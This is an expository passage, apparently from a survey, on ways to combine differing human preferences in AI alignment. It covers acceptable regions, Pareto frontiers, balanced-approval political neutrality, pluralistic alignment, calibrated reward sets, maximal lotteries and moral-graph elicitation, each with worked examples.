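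A less extreme approach is to maximise total welfare while setting a minimum for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In their data about AI answers, maximising total welfare, pooled training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than randomly chosen answers would have. Setting a minimum prevented this but reduced average welfare, mostly because satisfying a small number of people lowered everyone else's welfare. Whether those people deserve protection depends on what they want. A patient who needs frank answers has a better claim to protection than someone who wants the assistant to insult others.

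A compromise also has less authority if the people on both sides reject it. If sixty people want an open refusal to discuss a diagnosis, forty want the whole truth, and all of them dislike a half-truth most, averaging their positions gives the half-truth, which nobody could defend. The mean is a reasonable compromise only if people prefer a position halfway to their ideal to one at the opposite end.

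The argument for compromise is strongest when people have to share one outcome. A city can run its traffic lights in only one way at a time, so some residents will have to accept a policy they dislike. But if an assistant answers each person separately, and the answer affects nobody else, the forty people whose ideal point is 9 can reasonably ask why the other sixty should have any say in how candidly it talks to them.

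## What could replace a single ideal point?

When people don't have to share one answer, a developer can give each user their own ideal point, as PAL does. But this still assumes that each person has one best position. Other proposals change the target itself, either keeping the single point as a special case or dropping it.

### An acceptable region

The smallest change is to replace the point with a set S of acceptable options. The distance from an option x to the set is its distance to the nearest member:

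d(x, S) = the smallest ‖x − s‖ for any s in S

A set S of acceptable options could replace the single ideal point, with d as the distance from an option to the nearest member of S. Every acceptable option is then at distance zero. If S has only one member, d is the distance from an ideal point, so the ideal-point model is a special case of this one. Herbert Simon called stopping at an option that is good enough "satisficing."

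Suppose the user with the worrying symptom accepts any answer with candour between 5 and 9 and caution of at least 5. Answers A, at (9, 6), and C, at (5, 5), are acceptable. B, at (7, 3), is not, because its caution is two units too low. The user doesn't have to say how much caution they would trade for candour, because the weights make no difference inside this region.

A region can also have separate parts. This lets it represent a patient who finds a half-truth worse than either an open refusal or the whole truth, which a single ideal point cannot do. On an axis of how much the assistant reveals, the acceptable positions for this patient are 0 (an open refusal) and 10 (the whole truth). A half-truth at 5 is five units from both, which makes it the worst position on the axis.

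Xiong and Singh work with regions of scores. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give an answer a separate score for each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, where more is always better. A combination of scores z₁, …, z_m is acceptable if

(α₁z₁ᵖ + … + α_m z_mᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c

The weights α add up to 1, c is the threshold, and p, which is at most 1, determines how far a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. With p = 1, only the weighted average has to reach c. In the limit as p falls towards −∞, every score has to reach c. With equal weights and a threshold of 5, scores of 9 and 2 pass when p = 1, because their average is 5.5, but fail in the limit, because 2 is below 5.

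Xiong and Singh train a system on a weighted sum of its objectives, with weights that point from its current average scores to the nearest point in the region of acceptable scores. They recompute the weights as the scores change. For example, if every score has to reach 5, the nearest acceptable point to (9, 2) is (9, 5), so all the weight goes on the second objective.

How much this differs from ordinary training depends on the threshold, c. If p is 1 and c is at least as high as the best weighted average the system can achieve, getting as near as possible to the region is the same as maximising the weighted average, so the system is no longer satisficing.

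For several groups, Xiong and Singh look for scores that lie in every group's region. If the three users with ideal points at (7, 6), (5, 4) and (8, 3) each accept any answer within 3 units of their ideal, B is acceptable to all of them, although it is the first user's last choice. If they accept only answers within 2.9 units, none of the three answers is acceptable to everyone. Below about 1.77 units, no answer at any position would be acceptable to all three users. The developer must then combine the distances to the three regions, which again means choosing between the total, the squared total and the worst case.

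Regions are least convincing for values that have no natural stopping point. A donor who would be satisfied with saving 100 people has no reason, in this model, to save 300 at the same cost. The developer can add a rule that ranks acceptable options by lives saved, but then the ranking comes from the rule rather than the region.

### Objectives kept apart

A developer can also keep the objectives separate and ask only which options are efficient, meaning on the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no available option is better on one objective without being worse on another.

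| Option | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum, with weight w on helpfulness | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever w is, either P or Q has a weighted sum of at least 5, so no choice of weights selects R. This is because R lies below the straight line from P to Q, where the frontier bends inwards. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores selects R.

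An ideal point can also select R. If the ideal is (10, 10), the squared distances are 100 for P, 100 for Q and 72 for R. So a developer who wants to reach the inward parts of a frontier has to give up straight-line trade-offs but can keep ideal points. The selection still depends on the metric. If R were at (2.5, 2.5), its squared distance would be 112.5, and only a metric that gives more weight to the largest miss would select it.

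Tossing a coin between P and Q gives an average of 5 on both objectives, which is better than R, and averages matter for a system that answers millions of questions. But half of the system's answers would be completely unsafe, and few people would call that a balance between helpfulness and safety. Xiong and Singh define their regions by average scores, so such a mixture could count as acceptable.

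If people have ideal points and judge positions by ordinary distance from them, the frontier for one person is their ideal point, provided it is available. For the three users, the frontier is the triangle between their ideal points, including its edges. This rules out (9, 5), which majority voting could reach, but does not rank the positions in the triangle against each other.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, use a frontier to define political neutrality. They score each answer by how much each side of an issue approves of it, then choose the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal. To test this, they took 200 prompts from Reddit posts on 20 divisive American issues and had 7,434 people rate AI responses to them. Some responses were the models' default answers, some argued for one side, and some gave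 each side a short paragraph. These are some of the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both sides preferred the balanced answers. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 85% of the issues and was the most neutral of the eight responses for 60%.

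Weighted sums are sometimes good enough. On these averages, the balanced answer has the highest weighted sum of the eight responses whenever conservative approval gets between about 28% and 77% of the weight. The frontier bends outwards here, so a developer could find the compromise without a special method.

On average, people's approval fell by less than 10% when they got a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, but it fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Equal approval doesn't help decide whether such a person is right, so the method suits questions where a developer already thinks both sides deserve a hearing.

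Training one model on several objectives can also weaken its performance on each. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models on them. Training on toxicity alone reduced the toxicity score by 0.243. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced it by only 0.159, with no detectable gain in emotional awareness over training on toxicity alone.

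A developer who doesn't want to choose the trade-off can offer several systems. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of ways to combine the objectives. Someone still has to pick a policy, but they can see how the policies behave first.

### Many viewpoints

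*Pluralistic alignment* means aligning a system with several values or viewpoints without merging them into one score. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the range of reasonable positions in one answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public debate.) A steerable system answers from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. A distributional system gives each answer as often as people do, so if half the public wants more car-free streets, half of its answers favor them.

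*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) measured the first form with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Participants wrote down their view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on each other's statements. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. They found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that covered two of them would score 0.33.

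The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score for covering only the most common viewpoint on each question. The researchers suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

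A system can raise this coverage score by listing as many views as possible, since the formula doesn't penalize views that nobody holds. Stray and colleagues object that each added view makes the answer harder to read and can lower approval among people who reject that view. Wu and Bodhwani would pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold. If people hold four views and an answer lists those and four invented ones, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 50%.

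Language models cover the topics people raise better than the views people hold about them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by language models. When told to write as different personas, Gemini 2.5 touched on 98% of the topics in the human reviews, but every model covered far fewer of the perspectives. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models also present a narrower range of views once a user reveals a belief, which is when the other views would be most useful.

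With an Overton answer, people judge how the assistant discusses an issue rather than which policy it favors. Two people at opposite ends of an axis about abortion may have similar ideals for how an assistant should discuss abortion, and the balanced answers' approval scores suggest that this is fairly common. A single ideal point for the style of an answer may therefore be reasonable even when there is none for the policy. But a system that acts for people, for example by closing streets to cars, has to carry out one plan rather than describe three.

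Steerable systems have a separate ideal point for each perspective. Their main difficulty is that steering can move a model in the right direction but too far. Suppose 60% of a group agrees with a statement, and a model agrees 50% of the time. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model agrees 90% of the time. It was 10 percentage points from the group's rate and is now 30 points away, because it is answering as a stereotype of the group.

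Training on a group's own ratings avoids relying on the model's assumptions about the group. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035, and that models trained on liberals' ratings showed slightly more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. But raters within each group often disagreed, so a model that is accurate for the group as a whole can still represent its individual members poorly. If users choose the perspective instead, someone still has to decide which ones the system will refuse to adopt.

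Distributional pluralism has the drawback seen in the survey about dying patients, where a model that matches the public perfectly gives each user only an even chance of an answer they agree with. Matching the public as a whole can also hide errors about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50%. Distributional pluralism is better suited to systems that forecast opinion or suggest many ideas than to one that advises a patient.

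Ordinary alignment training seems to push models from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, an aligned model tends to combine in one long answer what the original model would have spread over several attempts.

### Sets of rewards

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign of disagreement that an average would hide. But separate ranges don't show whether two controversial answers please the same half of the users or opposite halves.

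Instead of a single ideal point, a set of complete reward functions can represent how people's preferences differ. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of these functions, with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

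Take the three users who rank the answers A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C.

| Reward functions | Prefer A to C | Prefer C to B | Prefer B to A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, ranking A-C-B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.222 |
| Two, ranking A-C-B and C-B-A, with equal weights | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.056 |
| All three, with equal weights | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0 |

A set with one member is an ordinary reward model, which may have an ideal point, so this approach includes the single ideal point as a special case. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they build an approximate one. They train a first reward model on the shares of people who preferred each answer, train the next on the remaining errors, adjust all the weights, and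 repeat.

The tests used four collections of comparisons, one of which had scores from models instead of human judgements. Sets of two to four reward functions had a lower error than any single reward function that always picks the same answer from a pair. That is a weak baseline, because a Bradley–Terry model also uses a single reward function but can predict shares between 0% and 100%. For the three users, a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores predicts 50% for every comparison and has an error of 0.028, half that of the set of two. But it describes all three users as indifferent, while the set preserves their distinct opinions.

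A set of reward functions that preserves all opinions also preserves terrible ones. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with people too often without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose the set's error is 0.01 and the best single reward function disagrees with people 20% of the time. At one natural setting of the theorem, the developer can remove only reward functions that disagree with people more than 100% of the time, which is impossible, so none can be removed.

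The reward functions also need not correspond to real people, because many sets of functions fit the same pooled comparisons equally well. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any calibrated set and leave open how to use it. A system could show the answers that score highest under each function, let the user choose a function, or pick one at random according to its weight.

The evidence for preserving disagreement is mixed. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating. But training on the average rating, which also merges disagreement into one number, reduced it by 0.229. Majority voting may therefore lose mostly information about how strongly people feel, rather than the existence of different viewpoints.

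### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery needs no scores at all. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery gives each option a probability p(a), and it is maximal if, for every option b,

the sum of p(a) × M(a, b) over all options a is at least 0

No option beats a maximal lottery on average. Nash learning is meant to achieve this property, and Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that ideal Nash learning produces a maximal lottery.

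If one option beats every other in a majority vote, it gets a probability of 1. On a single axis with single-peaked preferences, that option is the median ideal point, so the median rule is a special case of the lottery. The lottery is still defined if the majorities form a cycle. For the three users, each answer gets a probability of one third. With unequal groups, the probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities. If 45% of people rank the answers A-C-B, 35% C-B-A and 20% B-A-C, then A beats C by 30 points, C beats B by 60, and B beats A by 10. The lottery gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. Against A, for example, B's 10-point lead weighted by 0.3 cancels C's 30-point deficit weighted by 0.1.

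Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared maximal lotteries with standard reward learning by training small language models to name a favourite colour. In one simulated population, two in five people ranked red first, green second and blue third, while the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. The standard method chose red because red wins the most comparisons overall, even though a majority preferred blue to both other colours. When green was removed, the standard method chose blue. The model trained towards a maximal lottery chose blue with or without green. When preferences formed a circle, the maximal lottery model named each colour about a third of the time, while the standard method chose one colour arbitrarily.

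These experiments confirm that the training can follow the rule in a very simple case, but they aren't evidence that people would want the rule for moral questions. If 51% of people prefer one answer to all others, a maximal lottery always picks that answer, however strongly the other 49% feel, so it is less pluralistic than its name suggests. It spreads its probability only when majorities fail to agree on a winner. A patient might also reasonably object to receiving an answer by chance.

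### Targets other than preferences

These methods all start from what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that a system that serves one person in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, which may differ from what the user wants. When annotators choose the less harmful of two answers, they are applying a standard of harmlessness, and their choices are data for learning that standard rather than their personal tastes.

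Judging an assistant by the standards of its role explains some judgements better than preferences do. A user who would enjoy flattery can still recognise that a good assistant wouldn't flatter them. But role standards don't remove the trade-offs. A good medical assistant should be both candid and careful, and people who agree on that may disagree about which answer to give. If they can agree on how much candour and caution the role requires, the role has an ideal point. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject individual preferences as the source of the target, but their proposal still allows the target to be a point.

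In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reject preference orderings as a way to represent values because an ordering doesn't record why someone prefers one thing to another. Someone may put career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ordering would be the same. Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with principles written as plain text, which can support conflicting responses. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the underlying ideas.

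One proposed replacement is a "thick" model of value, which sets conditions on what counts as a value and records how values relate to one another. For example, a model might exclude goals that matter only as a means to something else, or require that a new value correct an error in an old one. A change of mind that passes such a test would count as progress, whereas the movement of an ideal point doesn't show whether the person has learned something or been manipulated.

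The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. It has three main steps.

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response.
2. Participants compare the resulting values and judge whether someone who moves from one to another in that situation becomes wiser.
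3. These judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm picks out the wisest values.

Some participants first proposed responses such as telling the girl not to do it because of what the Bible says. After the interview, they named considerations such as giving her a chance to consult more experienced mentors. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

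That is a high level of acceptance for such a divisive subject, but the interview may have achieved it partly by changing the question. Someone who believes that scripture settles the matter might say that the authority of scripture was the value, and that the interviewer replaced it with something vaguer. Any condition on what counts as a value will exclude some things that people sincerely care about. Edelman and colleagues accept that they must take a stance on what counts, and argue that supposedly neutral methods rely on a hidden one.

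The graph can also contain cycles, as majority votes can. If one majority thinks x wiser than y, another thinks y wiser than z, and a third thinks z wiser than x, the algorithm has to break the cycle somehow. Somebody also still has to choose a response that expresses the winning values, which is not part of the method. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

### When the system has to act

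A system with several viewpoints, rewards or values still has to produce an answer, so its developer needs a rule for combining them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weights, which may look neutral, depend on how the developer divides up the viewpoints. With three viewpoints, each gets a third of the influence. If the developer splits one into two slightly different versions, those two together get half the influence, even though nobody's views have changed. Weights based on the number of people who hold each view avoid this, but give small minorities very little influence.

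A developer who doesn't choose a rule for combining preferences still uses one implicitly. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, as such a rule. For example, standard reward learning implicitly uses the Borda count.

A system can choose an answer without ranking every possible answer. A maximal lottery gives probabilities to the three users' answers without placing any of them above the others. The rule for political neutrality picks the most evenly approved answer on the frontier, and a new answer can change which of the old ones are on that frontier. In both cases the choice depends on which options are available. Every system needs a rule for choosing from the options it has, but that rule need not be based on distances to a fixed point.
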